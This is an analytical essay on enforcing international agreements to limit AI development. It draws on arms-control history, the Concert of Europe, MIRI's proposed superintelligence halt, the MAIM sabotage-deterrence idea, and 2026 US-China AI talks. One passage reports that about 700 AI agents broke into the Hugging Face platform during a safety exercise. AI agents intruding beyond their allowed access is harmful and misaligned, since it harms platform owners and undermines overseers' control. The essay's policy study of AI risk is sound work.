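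The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, required a lot of its members but had weak enforcement. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding to some they knew about or suspected. The battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced, is weaker evidence because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by nearly 3,000 tons, but the US government claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight, so the managerial school could fairly blame that dispute on the treaty's wording.

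### Better enforcement, harder bargaining

Treaties might also be shallow because governments had little interest in deeper ones or couldn't agree on the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states must first settle which deal to choose, the distribution problem, and then enforce it. His condition for enforcement is the same as the one above, with continuous time in place of rounds. It is easier to meet when states care more about the future and detect cheating sooner. Between equally powerful states, even terms also make it easier to meet, because a state with a poor deal has less to lose by breaking it.

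But a long future also makes good terms more valuable, since the winner will enjoy them for longer. In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and each can hold out until the other concedes. Let *x* − *y* be the yearly difference between the better deal and the worse one, *r* the rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> their yearly costs without a deal. If neither concedes at once, the expected delay is

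(*x* − *y*)/(*r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)]).

With a difference of 1, costs of 5 for each side and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the states wait one year on average. If they care more about the future and discount it at only 5 percent, they wait two years on average. A treaty that both sides expect to hold may therefore be harder to agree on than one they expect to collapse.

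Fearon acknowledged that this result is less certain when negotiators can offer compromises between the two deals. Discount rates are also hard to measure, so he could offer only rough historical comparisons. Territorial disputes often last for decades, while governments quickly agree on short-lived measures such as joint action to steady a currency. This pattern fits the model, but there are also other reasons why territory is harder to compromise on.

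Fearon used the early Cold War to argue against Downs and colleagues. If weak enforcement had been keeping leaders from deals they badly wanted, they should have been looking for ways to strengthen it. But in 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He saw this as bargaining power that the United States shouldn't give up for little in return. A government confident of its lead in AI could reason the same way. Stronger penalties would then do little to persuade it to negotiate, and might make it bargain harder over the level at which to freeze development.

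Enforcement still matters. Fearon also pointed out that governments rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they think is unenforceable, so historians who study negotiations will mostly find arguments about terms. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 succeeded partly because it was easy to enforce. Each superpower could tell if the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and could then resume its own.

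### Who does the punishing

The injured party usually has the strongest reason to punish a violation and needs nobody's permission, but it bears the burden alone. A coalition can share that burden and do more damage to the violator, although each member would rather leave the work to the others. An international body can rule impartially, but it depends on its members to enforce the ruling. None of the three stopped Germany from remilitarizing the Rhineland in 1936.

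The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications in the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium, and classed any breach as a hostile act. Under the Locarno treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy promised to help against a flagrant breach, although each could first judge whether immediate action was necessary. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent his army into the Rhineland openly, so no inspection was needed to detect the breach.

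France had the most to lose, but its generals overestimated the German force and wanted to mobilise before responding, and its caretaker government was weeks away from an election. France also remembered acting alone in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, over unpaid reparations and met mass resistance and British disapproval. In 1936 Britain was unwilling to fight over a restriction that many Britons considered unfair. Italy was under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia. The League's Council declared Germany in breach but imposed no penalty. The treaty's written threat was severe, but carrying it out might have meant war, and each government could find a reason to wait.

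North Korea is an example of a country that was punished for cheating only after it had the weapons it wanted. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its reactor complex at Yongbyon, but a war could have devastated Seoul, so the United States instead negotiated a freeze in exchange for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003.

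The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice and set no penalty for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, referred North Korea's case to the United Nations Security Council. The Council imposed no broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. It later tightened them repeatedly, but by then it was trying to make North Korea give up weapons it already had. The coalition enforcing the sanctions also weakened as relations between its members worsened. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

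The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to prevent a Security Council veto from blocking enforcement. Iran limited its uranium enrichment, and other governments lifted sanctions. If any participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore the sanctions. This "snapback" was an unusually clever enforcement term, but it did not save the deal.

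The United States left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. It restored its own sanctions, which also deterred foreign companies from trading with Iran. Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. The deal allowed 3.67 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, most Security Council members replied that it had lost the right by leaving.

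In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback that August, shortly before the option expired, and the UN sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. The mechanism worked as designed, but years after the bargain had broken down. It could also penalize only Iran. A threat deters a state only if complying spares it the punishment, and Iran had already faced renewed American sanctions while it was complying. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need penalties that worked against both, and no outside power could easily impose them on either.

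### A coalition led by the rivals themselves

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers such a halt necessary to avoid a serious risk of human extinction. The two governments would be the first members of an executive council, which other states could join later.

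The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban new runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so companies had already passed the ceiling by 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 that year, would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could make smaller runs dangerous.

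Enforcement against states outside the coalition would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Members could respond to anyone found working towards superintelligence with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, and then with other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. These measures are fairly convincing against a smaller state, which would face the two leading AI powers together. They are much less convincing against the United States or China. If one cheated, only the other would have comparable power, and sanctions between them would hurt both economies.

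Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Abandoning the agreement is the same as the return to racing in Gan's game, and it has the same weakness. If a government joined because it feared extinction, others would be unlikely to believe that it would respond to cheating by building superintelligence itself.

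The draft adds to the difficulty because it would leave chips in use so that people could keep benefiting from current models. A state that broke away might then advance quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips and the factories that supply them could force such a state to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose to leave the chips in use because they expect strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules to be enough. In 1936, France and Britain had unmistakable evidence of a breach but lacked the will to enforce the rules.

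### Sabotage in place of a new race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, described a threat that doesn't depend on restarting the race. If a state bids aggressively to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly degrade its training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on it or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

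Rivals would have a motive to act whether or not they expected the project to work. If it succeeded, its owner could threaten their survival, and if its owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, with or without an agreement.

A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat to race. In the version of Gan's game where survival is worth 4, the injured state gets 3.0 by waiting and 2.8 by racing, but sabotage that restored the pause would give it 5.2, minus the cost of the operation. The state would be tempted even if sabotage carried a 40 percent chance of a war that left it with nothing, since 60 percent of 5.2 is still more than 3.0. The fear that makes the threat believable could therefore also lead a government to take an enormous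 risk.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state has to strike first, at a project whose purpose may be unclear, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. A large training run might be a bid for dominance or the next version of a commercial product. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but one that acts on suspicion may start a needless conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this danger through transparency into data centres and clear warnings about how each side would escalate.

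The threat may also become more violent as states defend themselves against it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides' AI development, but objects that states could protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival might even attack before the defences were finished. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, which would save lives if an attack came but might also make leaders more willing to order one.

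Two disputes over nuclear programmes offer some guidance, but neither shows that a government would bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival, or that the rival would accept the loss without retaliating. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, although it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran responded with missiles. Iran also restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

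The threat of sabotage is more likely to stabilise a rivalry if both sides' projects stay vulnerable, each can see what the other is doing, and both know what would provoke an attack. It is more likely to start a war if one side is about to make its project safe from sabotage, or if the two disagree about what would provoke an attack. The United States and China would have to negotiate most of the conditions that make MAIM safer, including access to each other's data centres. If one of them then hid or fortified a project, the other would have to decide whether that breach alone was worth an attack.

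## The case for regular consultation among a few great powers

In a concert, a few great powers consult regularly and avoid acting alone on matters that concern them all. Advocates want governments to use these consultations to deal with disputes before anyone breaks a rule. Each power learns which interests the others would fight for, and explains its own moves in advance so that the others don't mistake a sudden change for the start of an attack. Advocates argue that powers that keep consulting in this way can preserve peace without inspectors or sanctions.

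Regular consultation is especially attractive for AI because any fixed limit may soon be out of date. A limit on training compute would lose its value if researchers learned to build equally dangerous models with less. Governments that met every few months could take up the problem without reopening a treaty. They would also have more to bargain with, since a state that made a concession on AI could ask for one on tariffs or Taiwan.

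Gan's payoffs help to show when talking might be enough. Reassurance can make a difference only if a state would rather hold back when its rival does, as in the version where one state advancing alone is as dangerous as both. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.5, unanswered cheating 2.2, mutual racing 1.0, and restraint while the other races 0.4. If *q* is the probability that the rival will hold back, a state does at least as well by holding back when

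2.5*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) ≥ 2.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be at least two-thirds. Two governments that each put the chance at 60 percent would race, although both would prefer restraint. If regular meetings raised their estimates to 70 percent, both would hold back.

But a state planning to race also wants its rival to hold back, since its payoff is then 2.2 instead of 1.0, so it would give the same assurances as an honest state. *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (Aumann 1990) raised this objection to relying on talk in games of this kind. Meetings have to produce something that a dishonest government would be reluctant to provide, such as a visible concession or a long record of kept promises. The Concert of Europe is the best-known attempt to do this.

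### Meetings at fixed periods

In November 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed the alliance that had defeated Napoleon. In Article VI of their treaty, the Quadruple Alliance, they agreed to meet at fixed periods to discuss their common interests and the measures most likely to keep Europe at peace. But they didn't settle how often they would meet, how they would reach decisions or what would happen if one of them stayed away. The treaty's only enforcement clause committed them to provide troops if France attacked again.

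*The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) identifies four rules behind the Concert. The great powers claimed a special right to settle Europe's affairs. They would change its borders only together, or at least after consulting one another. They would meet periodically to resolve disputes, and they would look favourably only on conservative, non-revolutionary governments. The Concert had no permanent staff and few written procedures. Some scholars think this helped because it let the powers adapt to new circumstances.

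At the first meeting, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the allies ended their occupation of France and admitted it as a fifth member. Membership mattered because it let France pursue its aims through negotiation and gave it more to lose by attacking the settlement. But at the same congress, the other four secretly renewed their military alliance against France. France may therefore have accepted the settlement because it was included, because it was deterred, or both.

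### Revolutions in Naples and Spain

The powers soon disagreed about the purpose of their consultations. In 1820 revolutions in Spain and Naples forced their kings to accept constitutions. At a congress in Troppau that autumn, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to reverse revolutions that threatened other states, by force if necessary. Britain objected. Its foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, had already argued that the alliance existed to contain France and should not supervise the internal affairs of other countries.

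Austria sent an army into Naples in 1821 anyway. France invaded Spain in 1823, after the three eastern powers had backed the invasion at the Congress of Verona over British opposition. The regular congresses then ended.

The agreement's weakness was its scope. Article VI covered anything that affected the peace of Europe, but the powers had never agreed whether a revolution inside one country did. Meeting made the disagreement more obvious, and they had no procedure for settling it. Still, Britain didn't go to war for Naples or Spain, and the other powers didn't try to make it take part. The regular meetings lasted only seven years, but peace between the great powers continued for another three decades, so the fixed schedule can't have preserved it.

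### A new state in Belgium

Consultation worked much better in the 1830s, when the powers called a conference about a particular problem. In August 1830 the Belgians revolted against the Dutch king, William I, who had received Belgium in 1815 as part of a barrier against France. William asked the powers for help. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia wanted to send troops, and France warned that it would respond if Prussia intervened.

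Representatives of the five powers met in London that November. By the end of January 1831 they had agreed that Belgium should be independent and permanently neutral, and each had renounced any territory or special influence there. Under the agreement, Britain kept France away from Antwerp, France was rid of a hostile barrier state, and the eastern powers avoided a French conquest of Belgium. Violations would also be easy to detect, because an army in Belgium would be hard to hide.

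The bargain also depended on threats. When the Belgians offered their throne to a son of the French king, Britain objected and the king refused on his son's behalf. In August 1831 the Dutch invaded and a French army drove them back. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, warned of a general war unless the French left, and they did. Britain and France used a blockade and a siege to force the Dutch out of Antwerp in 1832, and the Dutch accepted the final terms only in 1839.

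The negotiators were lucky as well. In November 1830 a revolt broke out in Poland and kept the Russian army busy. Without it, Nicholas might have sent troops west before the conference had achieved anything.

### The road to the Crimean War

On a visit to London in 1844, Tsar Nicholas I discussed the future of the Ottoman Empire with British ministers. He left believing that Britain and Russia would consult each other if the empire collapsed. His foreign minister, Karl Nesselrode, recorded the understanding in a memorandum, but later British governments did not consider themselves bound by it.

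In 1853 Nicholas demanded a formal right to protect the Ottoman sultan's Orthodox Christian subjects. That July his troops occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube, in what is now Romania. The other four powers consulted, and their representatives in Vienna drafted a compromise that Russia accepted. The Ottoman government, which had not helped to draft it, insisted on changes, which Russia rejected. Britain and France abandoned the compromise after a leaked Russian document showed that Nesselrode read the original wording as giving Russia most of what it had demanded. The Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France entered the war on their side in March 1854.

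Several features of the Concert contributed to this failure. The Ottoman Empire, which had the most at stake, was not admitted until the peace treaty of 1856. Nothing prevented Russia from occupying territory first and negotiating afterwards, and the compromise hid a disagreement that the war then exposed. But better procedures might not have been enough. Napoleon III of France wanted to undo the settlement of 1815, so a quarrel that divided Russia from Austria and Britain suited him.

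The powers continued to hold conferences after the Crimean War. One in London in 1912 and 1913 helped to keep them out of the Balkan wars. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed another, but by then the powers had formed rival alliances, and Germany declined. Consultation can't prevent a war if a government whose participation is needed chooses not to attend.

### Why the peace lasted

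The great powers fought no wars against each other between 1815 and 1854. The simplest explanation is exhaustion. Two decades of fighting had left governments in debt and afraid that another war would bring revolution. Exhaustion explains the first few years more convincingly than the 1840s, especially since Europe was also exhausted in 1918 and was at war again 21 years later. But the memory of war may have lasted as long as the generation that fought it. Prince Metternich, who hosted the Congress of Vienna, directed Austrian foreign policy until 1848.

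Lascurettes writes that most scholars of the Concert no longer think traditional balancing can explain it, though others credit the balance of power, meaning that no state was strong enough to dominate the rest. Eighteenth-century statesmen also believed in the balance, yet they fought repeatedly. The allies still wanted a balance, but unlike their predecessors, they meant to manage it together. In a secret clause of May 1814, they promised to regulate a "real and permanent Balance of Power" among themselves.

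Jervis (1985), in *From Balance to Concert*, argued that concerts follow large wars against a state that tried to dominate the rest. The victors are used to working together, fear the defeated power and have seen the damage war does. In prisoners' dilemma terms, these conditions make mutual restraint more attractive and mutual conflict less so. Jervis identified three concerts, beginning in 1815, 1919 and 1945. The last two broke down within about a year, so a great war is not enough to sustain one. The United States and China have no recent common victory to build on. A serious AI accident might frighten them into cooperating, but that is speculation.

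*Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) argues that the peace after 1815 was due mainly to the territorial settlement. The negotiators at Vienna divided Europe so that enough states had both an interest in defending the new borders and the strength to deter anyone who wanted to change them. This made the settlement self-enforcing, so the powers did not need shared norms to maintain it. Palmerston's threat to France in 1831 fits this explanation well.

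Lascurettes counts Slantchev among the sceptics and replies that leaders spoke and acted very differently from how a theory of narrow self-interest would predict. For example, they often threatened one another at meetings but rarely carried out the threats. This could mean that they respected the rules, or that the threats worked.

A clearer test would be a case in which a power gave up something it could safely have taken. Russia came close to this in 1829, when its army defeated the Ottomans and reached Adrianople, about 200 kilometres from Constantinople. Tsar Nicholas I took only modest territory. But his advisers had concluded that a weak neighbour was more useful to Russia than a partition that would bring in the other powers. Russia may have held back because it was following the rules or because it expected to lose by breaking them.

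The Concert also did little about armaments. Tsar Alexander I suggested in 1816 that the powers reduce their forces together, and Castlereagh put him off. Britain and France, both members, competed to build steam warships in the 1840s and early 1850s. The Concert's history is therefore much better evidence that consultation can contain a crisis than that it can slow a race to develop new technology.

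### Counting wars with and without shared rules

Wallensteen (1984), in *Universalism vs. Particularism*, looked for a pattern beyond the Concert by dividing the years from 1816 to 1976 into eight periods. In four of them, the major powers tried to work out rules that all could accept, and in the other four they mostly pursued their own interests.

| | Periods with shared rules | Periods without |
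|---|---|---|
| **Years** | 1816–48, 1871–95, 1919–32, 1963–76 | 1849–70, 1896–1918, 1933–44, 1945–62 |
| **Total length** | 86 years | 75 years |
| **Wars between major powers** | 0 | 10 |

Military confrontations between major powers were also less common in the periods with shared rules, although they did not stop. If the labels were unrelated to war, the chance that all four peaceful periods would be labeled as having shared rules would be 1 in 70.

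That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because Wallensteen chose the labels knowing what had happened. A historian is more likely to notice shared rules in a peaceful period and rivalry in one that ended in war. Also, three of the four peaceful periods began just after a major war and the fourth just after the Cuban missile crisis, so fear or exhaustion might have produced both the rules and the peace. By 1963 nuclear weapons were another reason to avoid war.

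The result also depends on what counts as a war between major powers. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, during the last of the peaceful periods, but the conflict had fewer than the 1,000 battle deaths usually required to count as a war. Major powers also continued to fight smaller states, as the United States did in Vietnam. In Wallensteen's comparison, shared rules and peace tended to go together, which makes the rules harder to dismiss as empty talk, but the comparison can't establish that the rules came first.

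### Proposals for a new concert

*The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021) proposed a standing group of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. It would have a headquarters and permanent representatives but would discuss problems rather than vote on them. Members could still act alone when they believed their vital interests were at stake. This freedom would make the group easier to join, but it would also exempt the cases in which restraint matters most, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine less than a year after the article appeared.

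China, Russia and the United States held their own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The text Beijing published, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The Guardian cautioned at the time that it was unclear whether all three leaders or only China had issued it, according to HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*.

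For AI, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the more modest case that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The two governments have begun to do so, though they have already had to start again once.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Later that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

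Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). They settled more of the details in Washington that September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's official text, describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. It also provides for a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

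The White House described almost the same terms in a fact sheet that The Korea Times (2026) quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. It called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said both countries had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement is minor, but it shows that the two governments can describe even a short agreement differently.

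The channel would be most useful if an accident looked like an attack. In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in a passage that appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But a government could pass off a real attack as an accident, so a call might not convince the other side without evidence. Supplying that evidence could reveal how the calling government's systems work, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies here too.

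Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the September summit ended, it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

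A channel also works only if both sides use it. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing withheld contact when relations were bad, which is when an incident channel would matter most.

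### Human control, in two versions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

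In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither that account nor the fuller Chinese report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, mentions military decisions. In the fuller report, Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

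The American and Chinese versions could require different things. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests is involved in the decision, but may have little control over it if there is no time to check the target. A weapon that picks its own targets might count as under human control if an officer can switch it off. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

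The 2024 statement is narrower and easier to interpret, because it concerns a single decision. But it requires little of either government, since each already has strong reasons to keep its nuclear weapons under its leaders' control. Neither promise would be easy to verify, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether a person or a program chose to fire.

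The published terms are thin even compared with those of the Concert.

| Design feature | Concert of Europe | US-China AI arrangements, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Four great powers, then France | The United States and China |
| Meetings | At fixed periods, later when a crisis required them | An AI exchange due in November, with no later dates in the September texts |
| Consultation before acting | Expected for changes to borders | Not required |
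| Limits on the parties | No border changes without consultation | None on compute, training or research |
| Verification | No inspectors, but armies and borders were easy to observe | None |
| Enforcement | Troops promised against France; otherwise left to the members | None |
| Duration | At least 20 years for the alliance against France | Not stated |

For those who favour a concert, the dialogue's most important omission is a duty to consult before acting. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States took new steps to restrict China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The dialogue did not oblige the United States to give notice, although chip controls affect China's AI development more directly than almost anything else on the agenda. If both governments had promised advance warning, each could have learned from whether the other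 complied, even though the promise would not have settled the dispute.

Personal contact is the arrangement's strongest feature. Shenzhen was the third Trump-Xi summit of the year, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a fourth was expected in Miami in December. The two leaders were meeting more often than the Concert's sovereigns had. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". But Trump had two years left in office, and the last AI channel between the two countries had ended with a change of president.

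## The case that interests decide and design adds little

Talks on AI between Washington and Beijing have lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Sceptics of arms control think the same is true of every agreement between rivals. In their view, states sign limits on weapons they don't need and leave when they need those weapons again, so good terms result from good relations. Negotiators who copied the terms of a successful treaty would gain little, because those terms didn't make it succeed.

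The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, fits this view well. Most European countries joined at a time when few of them expected an invasion. Russia, China and the United States never joined. The convention's terms were still the same in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave. The danger of a Russian attack had grown, and all five, which border Russia, wanted to be able to use mines against one.

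Mearsheimer (1994) made the best-known academic version of the argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He argued that the most powerful states create institutions to protect or increase their share of world power, and that these have almost no effect of their own. In his account, the balance between American and Soviet power kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO merely reflected it. He also thought that states judge a bargain partly by who gains more, since a rival could turn a larger gain into military strength. An agreement could therefore fail even if it benefited both sides and neither could cheat unnoticed.

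Governments spend years negotiating institutions, which is odd if institutions matter so little. Mearsheimer attributed this to American policymakers' ideological dislike of realism, the theory that power and self-interest explain international politics. But that can't explain why Soviet leaders bargained just as hard over the details.

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more two states want to fight, the less they will accept limits that get in the way. Bauer summarizes Gray's claim as implying that arms control is possible only when it is unnecessary.

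Gray's paradox is hard to test, because a sceptic can treat any treaty between rivals as proof that they no longer needed it. A fair test requires evidence of hostility from before the signing. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and less than three weeks later Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. A sceptic can still call SALT I shallow, but that is a weaker claim than that agreement was impossible.

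### Opposed aims

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applied Gray's argument to the United States, Russia and China. He thinks the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China are arming to replace it and so have no reason to give up those arms for the sake of stability. The United States doesn't need arms control with Britain or France, and in his view it can't get a useful agreement with Russia or China. He doesn't oppose talks, but expects them to expose more disagreements than they resolve.

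His main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. American officials hoped that if both populations stayed exposed to attack, the Soviet Union would see no need for a large offensive force. But Trachtenberg writes that the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons for destroying American forces came after the treaty.

This example supports less than he claims. The ABM Treaty didn't limit offensive missiles, and the agreement that did still let both sides add warheads, so bad design could explain the build-up just as well as bad intentions. Neither country built a nationwide missile defence while the treaty was in force. The treaty's end fits the sceptics' view better, since the United States withdrew in 2002 once it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited.

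Trachtenberg's colleagues at the National Institute for Public Policy, where he is vice president, also think that arms control can do harm. In a 2026 paper, they argue that American officials are reluctant to accuse a rival of cheating because they want to protect the negotiations. The United States may then keep to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, gave a more moderate version of the argument, one that doesn't assume the rivals' aims are irreconcilable. Governments have to want a deal before it matters whether they can verify one, and nothing comparable to the Cuban missile crisis has since frightened them into wanting one. A government that seems eager for a deal also invites demands on other subjects. Russia, for example, might ask for concessions over Ukraine in return for nuclear limits. Weisiger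 wasn't confident that even a near miss would help, because it isn't obvious that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control.

### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

In the case of AI, the sceptics argue that a leader has no reason to freeze its lead when it could extend it, and a follower has no reason to make its lag permanent. Both governments' statements in autumn 2026 mostly fit this argument.

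In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. Donald Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed AI companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Later that month Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) contrasted this position with Xi Jinping's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

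At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust" rather than "globalist", which would make this an objection to strict rules of any kind. Trump was less hostile in an interview after the summit, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) in The Epoch Times. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, insisted that American companies had to keep their lead.

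Beijing talks more about governing AI together, but it did not offer to slow down in its statements that autumn. In July Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). When reporters asked about Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The essay had also called for continued limits on chip sales to China, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a plan for containment. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

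Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private, since a leader who wants a deal might still avoid looking eager. American policy is firmer evidence. The restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Lawder and Chiacu reported Bessent as saying China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips.

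Gray was also sceptical of such controls. In *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he compared modern limits on nuclear and missile exports to an emperor's ban in 455 on selling weapons to the barbarians. He wrote that politics and greed had made the ban only a partial and temporary success.

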